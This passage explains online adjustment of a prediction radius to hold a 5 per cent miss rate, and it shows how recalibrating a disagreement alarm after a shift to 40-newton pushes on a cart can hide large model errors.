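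Other methods adjust the radius during operation. One rule widens it by 0.95η after an outcome outside it and narrows it by 0.05η after one inside, where η is a small step size. As long as the radius stays within fixed limits, the share of outcomes outside it approaches 5 per cent in the long run. This guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, but the agent has to observe every outcome, and the misses can cluster. For example, 1,000 steps with 50 misses in a row and no others would still have a 5 per cent miss rate.

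Recalibration can make a disagreement alarm less useful. Suppose the cart's agent starts pushing with 40 newtons half the time, and the engineer recalibrates the alarm on the new transitions without retraining the model. The detector will again accept about 95 per cent of transitions, but these will include most of the 40-newton pushes, for which the model's predictions are wrong by 1.4 metres per second. Recalibrating the prediction error on the same data would instead widen the radius to about 1.4 metres per second.
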